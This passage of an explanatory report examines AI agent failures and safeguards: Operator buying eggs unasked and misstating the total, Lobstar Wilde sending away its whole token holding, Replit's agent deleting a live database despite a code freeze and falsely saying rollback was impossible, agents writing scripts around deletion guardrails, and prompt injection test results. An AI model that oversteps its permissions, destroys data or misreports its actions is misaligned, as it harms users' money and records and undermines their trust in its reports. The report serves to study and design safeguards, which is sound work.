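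Refusing without giving any safety information can also be dangerous, because someone who has run out of a medicine or has bad side effects may simply stop taking it. Nelson's first conversation ended with a refusal, and he still wanted to take the drug. Harm reduction, a public health approach, gives people who will use drugs anyway accurate information about the dangers. A chatbot taking this approach could name combinations that can stop a person's breathing and describe the signs of an overdose, but decline to suggest amounts or praise a user's plan. It is unclear whether this leads to fewer injuries than refusing, since nobody appears to have studied where people turn after a chatbot refuses them.

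Advice to seek help works only if the chatbot's other replies are consistent with it. ChatGPT urged Nelson to get emergency help for his overdose, then answered other questions about drugs for hours. It should have gone back to whether he had called for help before discussing anything else. Advice to see a doctor is also of little use to someone who doesn't have one or who is writing at midnight. A pharmacist can often answer a question about a medicine without an appointment, and in the United States a poison control centre gives free advice by telephone at any hour. If someone has signs of an overdose, the chatbot should begin its reply by telling them to call an ambulance, so that a confused reader will see it.

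## The AI agent that bought eggs without permission

In the medicine cases, people came to harm by acting on what ChatGPT wrote, but OpenAI's agent Operator could act for its user. In early February 2025, technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43 with his credit card without his permission. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before buying anything and had published test results for that safeguard two weeks earlier.

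### From a search to a purchase

Operator was a preview for people who paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro. Its language model received screenshots of a web browser and responded with clicks and typing. Fowler used it for a week and described the results in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). It booked a restaurant table for him and changed one of his privacy settings on Facebook. It also missed a minus sign on a website and told him about an internet plan for $13 a month, when the plan cost $13 less than the $68 he was paying.

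Fowler told Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs" that a shop would deliver to him, and gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services. Operator found a dozen for $5.99 on one of them, Mercato, but the site had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It went to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

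The eggs cost $13.19. Operator added a $3 tip and a $3 priority fee, and Instacart charged $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag, bringing the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase only afterwards and gave the total as $19.68. Fowler thinks Instacart's checkout screen probably obscured some of the fees. But no combination of the charges on the final bill adds up to $19.68, so Operator cannot simply have overlooked a few of them. It may have read an earlier estimate.

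The alert, the itemised bill and the carton on Fowler's doorstep are strong evidence that the purchase happened. The cause is less certain, because Fowler could reconstruct only some of Operator's steps. OpenAI told him Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which implies it knew of other cases, and promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. Viral stories from 2026 about agents on much larger shopping sprees should be considered unverified unless they have records like Fowler's.

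### Four errors in one purchase

Operator seems to have treated a request to find eggs as an order to buy them, though most people would understand the difference. But OpenAI advertised ordering groceries as one of Operator's uses, and Fowler had supplied an address and logins, as a customer placing an order would. His remark about adding eggs to check the price may have made the instruction even less clear.

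Fowler gave Operator his logins so that it could see prices. The logins also let it use the credit cards he had saved with those services, which he had not thought about. Shopping sites rarely offer a login that allows browsing but not buying. Because Operator used the website as a person would, Instacart probably could not tell that the order did not come from Fowler.

A tester for AARP, an American organisation for older people, had a better experience. In AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, Operator prepared to buy a laptop, flights and groceries but stopped before paying. It also asked whether a different brand of plant-based hot dogs would do. But the tester had not supplied any payment information, so Operator could not have completed the purchases. The tests are weak evidence that its confirmation step worked, though they do show that withholding card details prevents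 unwanted purchases.

If the model mistook Fowler's message for an order, it may also have mistaken it for the permission it was supposed to seek, which would explain why it didn't ask for confirmation. If so, a safeguard that relies on the model understanding the user is most likely to fail when the model has misunderstood.

Even if Operator had asked for permission, it might have given Fowler the wrong total, and he would have approved a purchase of $19.68 but paid $31.43. Users can't correct a mistake that the confirmation request doesn't show.

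### Learned and enforced confirmation

At each step, Operator's model chose whether to click, type, scroll or write to the user. OpenAI trained it to ask the user for confirmation before a purchase, but the browser carried out a click on the order button like any other click. Apparently no separate program checked whether Fowler had agreed. Such training gives a model a strong tendency to ask for confirmation but doesn't guarantee that it will.

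With an enforced confirmation step, the payment software withholds the money until the user approves the purchase through something the model cannot operate, such as the fingerprint sensor on the user's phone. The model may still mistake a search for an order and try to buy the eggs, but the payment will not go through.

Operator had one enforced safeguard, called watch mode. On sites where mistakes could be especially harmful, such as email services, it paused Operator when the user became inactive or left the page. Watch mode was evidently not active on Instacart, since Operator carried on after Fowler walked away. It would probably have prevented the purchase, but Fowler would have had to stay and watch while Operator searched for eggs.

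OpenAI has since changed how its models learn when to ask for confirmation. Until 2026 it trained a single confirmation policy into the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a new approach, in which the system prompt contains the policy and the model learns to follow whatever policy appears there. This lets OpenAI correct a faulty rule quickly and lets businesses that build agents on the model set their own rules. The policy is still a learned safeguard, because the model has to recognise that a rule applies and then obey it.

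The distinction also matters when someone attacks the agent. In a prompt injection, the model mistakes text in a web page or email for instructions, such as an instruction to buy something. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a test on 31 such scenarios, chosen because earlier versions of the model had been susceptible to them. The finished model was still susceptible in 23% of them, compared with 62% without safeguards, although OpenAI considered only one of the remaining cases truly concerning. If a purchase requires the user's fingerprint, text on a web page can't authorize it, even if the text causes the model to act as though the user has already agreed.

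### What OpenAI's tests measured

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI gave a version without safeguards 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, and included an email to the wrong person, a medication reminder set for the wrong date and the wrong item in a food order.

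OpenAI then tested the confirmation step on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the finished model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, so it went ahead without asking about one time in 12. Fowler's experience is consistent with that result, though the card gives no separate figure for purchases.

OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%. This is so close to the 92% that it seems to assume users would notice nearly every error that the agent showed them. A simple model makes the assumption visible:

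errors that get through = errors × (1 − a × c)

Here a is the share of risky actions that the agent asks about first, and c is the share of mistaken requests that the user notices and rejects. With 13 errors and a = 0.92, about one error gets through if the user catches every mistaken request (c = 1), and about seven do if the user catches half (c = 0.5). The formula assumes that the agent is equally likely to ask whether or not it has misunderstood the user, which the egg purchase gives reason to doubt.

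In May 2025 OpenAI gave Operator a newer model. When OpenAI (2025) reran the confirmation test, the agent now asked before every financial transaction. In July the company replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent, whose results are in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI introduced an improved test with GPT-5.4 and published further scores in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

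| Agent or model | Date | Asked before financial transactions | General confirmation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, first model | January 2025 | Not given | 92% |
| Operator, second model | May 2025 | 100% | 94% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 98% | 93% |

The small differences between rows mean little, because the tests changed. In the July 2025 card, for example, OpenAI gave the two Operator models slightly lower scores than it had before. It also believed that ChatGPT agent's true rate was above 91%, because many apparent failures were errors in the test. The results for financial transactions are more informative. They suggest that OpenAI largely fixed the fault Fowler encountered, at least in situations like those it tested, but that the fix did not always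 work in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

These tests measure how often the agent asks permission when it should, so an agent that asked before every click would get a perfect score but be almost useless. The tests also reveal little about how agents handle unclear requests, and Fowler's request may have been unclear to Operator.

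OpenAI reports a harder test for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The models worked in realistic office software with deliberately ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but there was a safe way to complete every task. The table shows the rate of unauthorised transactions, first without the confirmation policy in the system prompt and then with it, as in normal use.

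| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so these rates do not predict how often shoppers will get purchases they did not approve. They also show how much a score depends on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol asked before 98% of financial transactions in July, yet made unauthorised ones at a rate of 7.4% in the harder test, even with the policy. The written policy lowered the rate a lot for the GPT-5.6 models but less for Astra, whose rate was already much lower without it. No model's rate reached zero, which is a good reason to have software enforce the confirmation as well.

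### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI introduced an enforced confirmation step on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. At first, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers who are adults in the United States can use it, through dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase.

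The user adds a card to the wallet once. When the agent finds something to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The payment network issues a payment token only after this approval, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, and the shop charges it instead of the real card. Neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card details. The wallet also keeps a record of what the user approved.

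If Operator had been able to pay only in this way, it could still have mistaken Fowler's search for an order, but the purchase would have needed his approval. The approval screen might still have shown the wrong total, $19.68, if the agent supplied that figure. A token that works only for the approved amount would solve this problem, because the shop's attempt to charge $31.43 would fail. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, used tokens restricted to particular merchants and amounts. OpenAI launched that feature in autumn 2025 but soon changed course, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

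A wallet's security check covers only purchases made through the wallet. Operator paid with a card that Fowler had saved on Instacart. An agent logged in to an account with a saved card might be able to do the same today, unless other software stops it. Users can protect themselves by removing saved cards from any account they let an agent use, although they then have to re-enter the card for their own shopping.

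Agents also depend on shops accepting them as customers. OpenAI warns that some websites may block agents by accident and that fraud checks may reject their legitimate purchases. Some companies deliberately keep agents out. Amazon does not let outside agents buy on its site, and United Airlines announced in the week of the launch that it would stop them from booking tickets.

### Approval fatigue and delegation

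Every confirmation request takes some of the user's attention, and people who receive too many may start to approve them without reading, which is called approval fatigue. If each of OpenAI's 100 test tasks had produced one request, 87 of the requests would have been for tasks the agent had done correctly. A user who gets used to saying yes may miss the wrong food order. More accurate agents could strengthen this habit, because users would see even fewer mistakes.

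Frequent interruptions also defeat the purpose of an agent. Fowler considered Operator's constant pauses for information one of its biggest limitations. Sherwood News concluded that supervising it would probably take longer than doing the task oneself. OpenAI now treats needless requests for confirmation as a fault and measures how often its models make them.

ChatGPT Wallet limits the problem by running its security check at the moment of payment, when the items and price are known. A fingerprint takes a second or two, which is little compared with the up to ten minutes Operator spent on the eggs. But the fingerprint proves only who approved the purchase. Someone who unlocks a phone the same way many times a day may approve a wrong total just as automatically. The approval screen would be more useful if it highlighted anything unexpected, such as a price above the agent's first estimate.

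OpenAI expects that users will eventually be able to skip the check on each purchase and "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", within limits on spending, product categories or time periods that they approve in advance (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) had already reported in June that the two companies wanted agents to complete purchases without a manual checkout each time. Visa says its own systems will enforce the user's limits, which would make them more dependable than limits the agent is only trained to follow.

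Delegation makes sense for cheap things that people buy regularly, such as the same groceries every week, and for purchases that cannot wait until the user is awake. But an advance limit would not necessarily have helped Fowler. A weekly grocery limit of $50 would have allowed the eggs, because a spending cap limits the amount spent but does not ensure that the user wants the purchase. The record of his advance approval might also have made the charge harder to dispute.

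Visa has described another check that might have caught the error. Mark Nelsen, its head of consumer products, told AARP that the agent would log the shopper's instructions so that they could be compared with the purchase it was about to make. Comparing "find the cheapest" eggs with an order for eggs at more than twice Mercato's price should trigger a warning. But the software making that comparison has to interpret the instructions, and could misread "find" just as Operator apparently did. A simpler remedy is to make buying a separate permission that is off by default and that the user must switch on for each task. Someone who only wanted to compare prices would then never have to approve or reject a purchase.

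## A mistaken token transfer and a deleted database

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 worth of a cryptocurrency and instead sent its entire holding of 52.4 million tokens. Seven months earlier, a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a customer's live database after he told it to change nothing. Lobstar Wilde was one man's experiment with his own wallet, and Replit's agent is a tool for building software. But a company gives a language model similar powers when it lets a customer service chatbot issue refunds or edit customer records.

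### How much the tokens were worth

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, a framework for running agents. He gave it an account on X and a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and asked it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a coin called LOBSTAR and gave the agent about 5% of the supply, along with a fee from every trade. The agent often bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR for people who begged it for money, then mocked them in public.

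A user called "treasure David" wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent sent him all its LOBSTAR tokens, which he sold within about 15 minutes for around $40,000.

News reports valued the same tokens at anywhere from $250,000 to $550,000, mainly because the price was changing quickly. Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, gives $250,000 at the time of the transfer and more than $420,000 later. The agent's post about the mistake also mentioned "a quarter million dollars". Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, reports that $441,788 appeared with the transaction. Some reports treat this as the value at the time of the transfer, but it may reflect the price when someone later viewed the transaction.

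| Amount | Price per token it implies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About $40,000 | 0.08 cents | What the recipient received |
| $250,000 | 0.48 cents | Market value, probably at the time of the transfer |
| $441,788 | 0.84 cents | Market value shown with the transaction |
| Almost $550,000 | 1.05 cents | Market value after the story spread |

A market value multiplies the number of tokens by the latest price, but nobody could have sold a twentieth of all LOBSTAR at that price. Coins like this commonly trade against a pool of tokens and money, and each sale into the pool lowers the price. In a common design, the seller receives

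money received = M × s / (T + s)

where M is the money in the pool, T is the number of tokens in it and s is the number sold. Suppose a pool holds $50,000 and 10 million tokens, which makes the price 0.5 cents. Someone who sells 50 million tokens gets about $41,700, though their market value was $250,000. The pool in this example is invented, but it shows how the recipient could have ended up with so little. Pash could not have sold the tokens quickly for $250,000 either, so that figure overstates the cash he lost.

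### A unit error or a forgotten balance

An X user called Branch suggested that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but confused the decimal places and sent 52.439 million. The theory spread quickly. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) states that the agent transferred 1,000 times the intended amount.

Such an error is possible because blockchain software stores amounts as whole numbers of a tiny unit, and the size of that unit varies between tokens. LOBSTAR has six decimal places, so one token is a million units, while SOL has nine. A program that converted 52,439 LOBSTAR into units using SOL's nine places would send exactly 1,000 times the intended amount. Branch's post, which HodlFM reproduces, attributes the nine places to USDC, a coin tied to the dollar, but USDC has six on Solana.

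The weak point is the figure of 52,439 tokens, which looks like the amount sent divided by 1,000 and so cannot count as separate evidence. At the two best-known valuations, 52,439 tokens would have been worth $250 or $442. Branch valued 4 SOL at $366 and Pash valued it at $320, so the match is only rough. More importantly, the agent sent everything it had. If it had mistakenly multiplied a smaller gift by 1,000, the result would have equalled its whole balance only by coincidence.

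Pash explained the amount in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash. The agent had stopped working because one of its messages contained a tool name over the model provider's 200-character limit. Pash could not reload the conversation, so he started a new one. The agent's saved notes survived, but it had never written down that it owned 52 million tokens. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step.

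Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent picked up the habit of giving tokens to beggars from them, but didn't learn how many tokens it already held. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR for treasure David and only then checked its balance. It found 52 million tokens, treated them all as the new purchase and sent them all.

This is the better explanation, though it depends on Pash's word. It conflicts with the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, whose machine-written summary attributes the transfer to a misreading of the stranger's request. By Pash's account, the agent interpreted the request correctly but misread its own balance.

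Some X users suspected a publicity stunt. Pash stood to gain from one, because publicity brought trades and the agent earned a fee on every trade. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports about $42 million of trading within 24 hours, and Pash says the wallet ended the day with over $300,000. Godbole quotes a user who noticed that the recipient had moved his $40,000 to another wallet that already held $50,000. The recipient may therefore not have been poor, but this does not connect him with Pash. Oramas adds that the recipient had asked other users for money to pay the transaction fee, which suggests he was an unprepared stranger, though the request would have been easy to fake. HodlFM found no public confirmation that anyone had staged the transfer. Pash's retrospective cannot settle the question, because anyone who staged the transfer could also have invented an explanation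 for it.

### The deleted database

Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the business community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. In this approach, known as vibe coding, a user describes the software and a language model writes it. Lemkin told the agent to "freeze" the code and, by his account on SaaStr, gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes and deleted live records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies from the app's database of business contacts.

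When Lemkin asked why, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. It also scored the damage at 95 out of 100. Its explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because language models produce plausible explanations whether or not they match what happened inside the system. A more useful clue from Lemkin's account is that the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty.

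The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. LatestLY reported that he later posted that "the rollback did work". Replit had already published the correct information, as Air Canada had about its bereavement fares. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation stated that a rollback covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent and given up on his data, its false claim could have done as much harm as the deletion.

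Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". As with the egg purchase, the evidence for this case is the customer's record and the company's admission.

In a post that PulseAugur excerpts, Replit also acknowledged the weakness that had made the deletion possible. Its apps had until then used "a single database for both development and live customer data", though Lemkin had assumed there were two. Within days, Replit began giving new apps separate databases, so the agent could experiment on one without touching the other. Fortune (2025) reports that Masad also announced a better rollback system and a planning mode, which lets users discuss a project with the agent without risking the live code. The planning mode comes closest to what Lemkin wanted from his freeze. Separate databases alone would have protected his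 contacts, but the agent could still have rewritten his code.

### Instructions and permissions

Lemkin's freeze and Pash's instruction to Lobstar Wilde to "make no mistakes", apparently a joke, were both messages in a conversation. Like Operator's training to ask before buying, such messages affect what a model is likely to do but not what the software lets it do. Replit's agent was able to delete the database because it had permission to, and Lobstar Wilde was able to send the tokens because it could transfer any amount from the wallet.

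Replit's agent broke an explicit rule, while Lobstar Wilde had no rule against large gifts and was wrong about a fact. A model that obeyed every instruction would have left Lemkin's database alone but might still have given away Pash's tokens. A limit in the software works against both kinds of failure because it applies regardless of why the model issued the command.

Security engineers follow a principle called least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. An agent that builds an app needs access to the database's structure and perhaps some sample records, but it rarely needs to delete real ones. Replit now tells customers that its agent reads live data through a replica, a copy it cannot change. Pash could have applied the same principle by keeping a few hundred dollars in a separate wallet for gifts. According to SolanaFloor, he had taken the opposite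 approach, advising developers to shape an agent's personality and desires instead of telling it what not to do.

Lemkin got his data back because Replit had kept earlier versions. Such backups are a good safeguard for records, provided the agent cannot delete them and someone has checked that they can be restored. They don't help with a cryptocurrency transfer, which nobody can reverse without the recipient's cooperation. If a refund goes to the wrong customer, the company can ask for the money back but may not get it. The harder an action is to undo, the more the deployer has to rely on limits that apply before the agent acts.

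The same methods suit a customer service chatbot. One that only tells customers where their parcels are can have read-only access to the orders. If a chatbot also issues refunds, the payment software can reject any refund larger than the customer's original payment, regardless of what the chatbot has been told or has misunderstood.

### A cap, a balance check and a delay

Any of three simple rules in Lobstar Wilde's wallet software would have changed the outcome. The settings below are invented, and the prices are based on an assumed value of 0.48 cents per LOBSTAR at the time.

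The first rule is a cap of 100,000 tokens per transfer, or about $480. The wallet would have refused to send 52.4 million. But a cap on single transfers does not stop repeated ones, and 525 gifts of the maximum size would have emptied the wallet. A daily cap deals with this:

largest loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

If the daily cap is 500,000 tokens and the owner notices after two days, the agent could lose at most a million tokens, about 2% of its holding. A cap set in tokens allows larger dollar losses as the price rises. At 1.05 cents per token, the limit of 100,000 tokens would allow a gift of $1,050. A cap in dollars avoids this but needs a reliable source of prices.

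The second rule is a balance check, in which the software works out how many tokens the agent has just bought:

tokens bought = balance after the purchase − balance before it

If the wallet held 52,377,000 tokens before the purchase and 52,440,000 after it, the agent had bought 63,000, worth about $300. The software would then allow a gift of at most 63,000 tokens. This rule targets the mistake Pash describes and doesn't depend on the agent's memory, but it would do little against other failures. HodlFM mentions an attacker who broke into the dashboard of aixbt, another trading agent, and had it send away about $106,000 in cryptocurrency. No purchase preceded the theft, so there was nothing to subtract, but a cap would have limited the loss.

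The third rule is to delay large transfers. The wallet could send small gifts at once but hold anything above 100,000 tokens for 24 hours and alert the owner, who could cancel it. The delay has to be long enough for a person to see the alert. When Pash woke up on the day of the transfer, his agent had already been inactive for more than six hours, so a one-hour delay might have passed while he slept. The delay also has to come before the transfer, because the recipient needed only 15 minutes to sell everything. A delay only on unusual transfers would seldom interrupt him, unlike a confirmation step on every purchase.

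### The March 2026 study of disobedient agents

Two cases cannot show how common such failures are. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched for more cases on X, where Lemkin had first reported his. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI system's developers or deployers want, but they also count agents that openly ignored an instruction.

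The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded nearly 95% of them as irrelevant. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 on how convincingly they showed scheming or related behaviour, and 895 scored 5 or higher. After merging reports of the same event and removing experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents.

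The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), another machine-written summary, overstates the evidence by describing these as nearly 700 documented real-world cases. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a score that allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring case, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after he rejected its code.

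The scoring is also uncertain. On 52 test posts, Claude's scores agreed with those of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect). But the researchers had picked those posts to include examples of each behaviour, while real cases were rare among the 183,420. If Claude had wrongly given just one post in 400 a score of 5 or more, about 460 of the 895 reports would be false. A test on 52 posts cannot rule out such a low error rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told Claude to choose the lower score when in doubt, which probably helped. They acknowledge that some reports may still be fake or exaggerated.

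The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI by a factor of 1.3, so a general rise in complaints about AI does not explain the whole increase. But these comparisons do not adjust for growth in the use of agents, so the study, like the incident databases, cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

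The count also leaves out many costly mistakes. Claude had instructions to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, which would exclude an agent that misread its own balance, however much money it gave away.

The study is more useful for finding kinds of failure that a deployer should test for. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe coding agents that got around guardrails against deleting files and destroyed important ones. Blocking one command is a weak safeguard if the agent can write a script that does the same thing. It is safer to set the restriction in the permissions of the database or file system, under an account whose settings the agent cannot change.

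## AI agents inside customers' bank accounts

A company can restrict its own agent, but a bank has much less control when a customer gives an outside agent their account password, because the agent then has all the customer's permissions. In October 2026 Axios reported that large American banks were finding such agents in customers' accounts. The report did not identify anyone who had lost money, but several banks have since adopted terms that would make the customer bear any loss such an agent causes.

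### What Axios reported

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that major banks were detecting "unauthorized third-party AI agents" in accounts. Her sources were mostly unnamed. "Unauthorized" here means that the bank had not approved the agent. In most of these cases the customer had let it in, although most banks require customers to log in themselves. Mills told CBS News, for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in many cases customers had simply given an agent their username or password.

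In other cases, agents contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the user's instructions. The evidence for this independence is weaker, because a bank can see a login and the actions that follow but normally can't see what the customer told the agent. An agent that phones the bank may have exceeded its instructions, or it may be finishing a task in a way its user would accept. Mills's sources said many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. A customer's complaint could show that an agent acted without instructions, but Mills doesn't describe any such complaints.

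Mills reports no losses, only executives' fears of them. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately verify her account and that not all the banks she named had confirmed an incident. Morgan Stanley told Mills it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although her sources said it had begun blocking outside agents. Both statements can be true, since a bank may block agents as a precaution and may not regard an agent that a customer let in as rogue.

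Some banks had already begun restricting agents before the report. On 13 October JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank blocked some of the services through which agents use customers' passwords to move money. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, counts six firms that had restricted outside agents since mid-October: JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Schwab.

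### Why the bank cannot tell who is logging in

A password shows only that whoever entered it knows it. If a bank's software checks only the username and password, it gives the same access to a customer, an AI agent that uses her login to pay her electricity bill, and a thief who has stolen her password.

Banks also check signals such as the device, the internet address and the typing speed. But an agent working in Ana's browser shares her device and address. An agent on a developer's servers has an unfamiliar address and types like a machine, as a thief's software might. A one-time code sent to Ana's phone would stop a thief who had only her password, but it would not distinguish Ana from her agent if she gave the agent the code or let it read her messages.

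Even a bank that recognised Ana's agent could not be sure whose instructions the agent was following. A thief could use a prompt injection like those OpenAI tested on Operator to make an agent she had authorised send the money.

### Read-only access, separate credentials and blocking

Most banks now offer read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills, and they already allow it for budgeting programs such as Quicken. An agent with this access can warn Ana that she is about to overdraw her account, but it can't move her money. It can still leak details of her salary and spending. Read-only access also doesn't limit what an agent can buy with a card saved at a shop, which is how Operator paid for the eggs.

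To give her agent separate credentials, Ana logs in on the bank's own website and chooses what the agent may do. The bank then gives the agent its own token, which is a secret code. Many websites already do this through OAuth, a standard way to delegate access without sharing a password. The bank could see which payments came from the agent, restrict it to companies Ana had paid before, and cancel the token without changing her password. *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the industry should settle how to identify agents first because everything else depends on it. JPMorgan says it is working on a safer form of access.

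A token limits an AI agent only as precisely as its permissions are written. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, points out that a token the user approved weeks earlier can still allow a purchase today, when the user has asked the agent only to search.

A bank that blocks AI agents prevents mistakes by every agent it can recognise. But agents that openly identify themselves are the easiest to recognise, so a complete ban gives developers a reason to make their agents look human. It also stops customers from using agents for low-risk tasks.

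### The case for letting customers use agents

People have long had relatives or accountants help with their money, and an AI agent could do some of that work for less. Suppose Ana keeps $20,000 in an account that pays 0.1% interest while an equally safe account elsewhere pays 4%. Moving the money would earn her $780 more a year, and an agent could watch the rates and move it again when they changed.

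Ana's bank would lose a cheap source of funds, as Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna*, so banks have a commercial motive for keeping agents out as well as a concern for safety. Banks are also building their own agents, and Citi's new terms on outside agents do not apply to its own. A rule that barred an outside agent but allowed an equally fallible one from the bank would be hard to justify on safety grounds alone.

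The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 entitles American consumers to their account information, and defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for someone. Congress wrote this definition long before AI agents existed, and the right does not cover payments, so it supports read-only access better than it supports letting an agent move money. For payments, separate credentials for the agent seem the best compromise, because the customer can delegate a task and the bank can still limit what the agent does.

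### Six banks' warning and the new terms

On 22 September 2026, a month before the Axios report, six banks published a joint warning about shopping agents. They were NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank. According to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks found customers enthusiastic about agents but worried that one might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose money to a scam. Customers also did not know whether they would be protected or whom to ask for help.

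The banks warned that agents might type card details directly into websites or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. They proposed that companies disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, explain more clearly how agents make decisions, and protect customers' data. Disclosure would help with the identification problem, at least when companies comply. The proposals Reuters lists do not include a rule on who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake.

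Several American banks have since answered that question in their own favour. Colliander explains that Wells Fargo's terms of 24 November treat an agent's instructions as if the customer had initiated and approved them, even if the agent went beyond what the customer told it to do. JPMorgan changed its terms on 27 October so that customers who let an outside AI into their accounts accept all the risks and losses. Citi's customers bear the loss even if someone hacks the AI tool or it leaks their login details. PNC changed its terms in the same week as Citi, and Citizens has sent its customers a similar message.

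These terms may not be enforceable in every case. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both state that their terms apply only as far as the law allows, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

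### What counts as an unauthorised transfer

Regulation E, the federal rule that implements the act, covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the loss or theft normally loses no more than $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it can lose more.

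The definition has an exception that matters a great deal for agents. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the card, password or other means of access. The exception lasts until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. According to the official commentary on the rule, a customer who gives someone access and permission to make transfers is liable even if that person goes beyond that permission. Someone who lends a nephew a bank card to withdraw $40 bears the loss if he withdraws $400.

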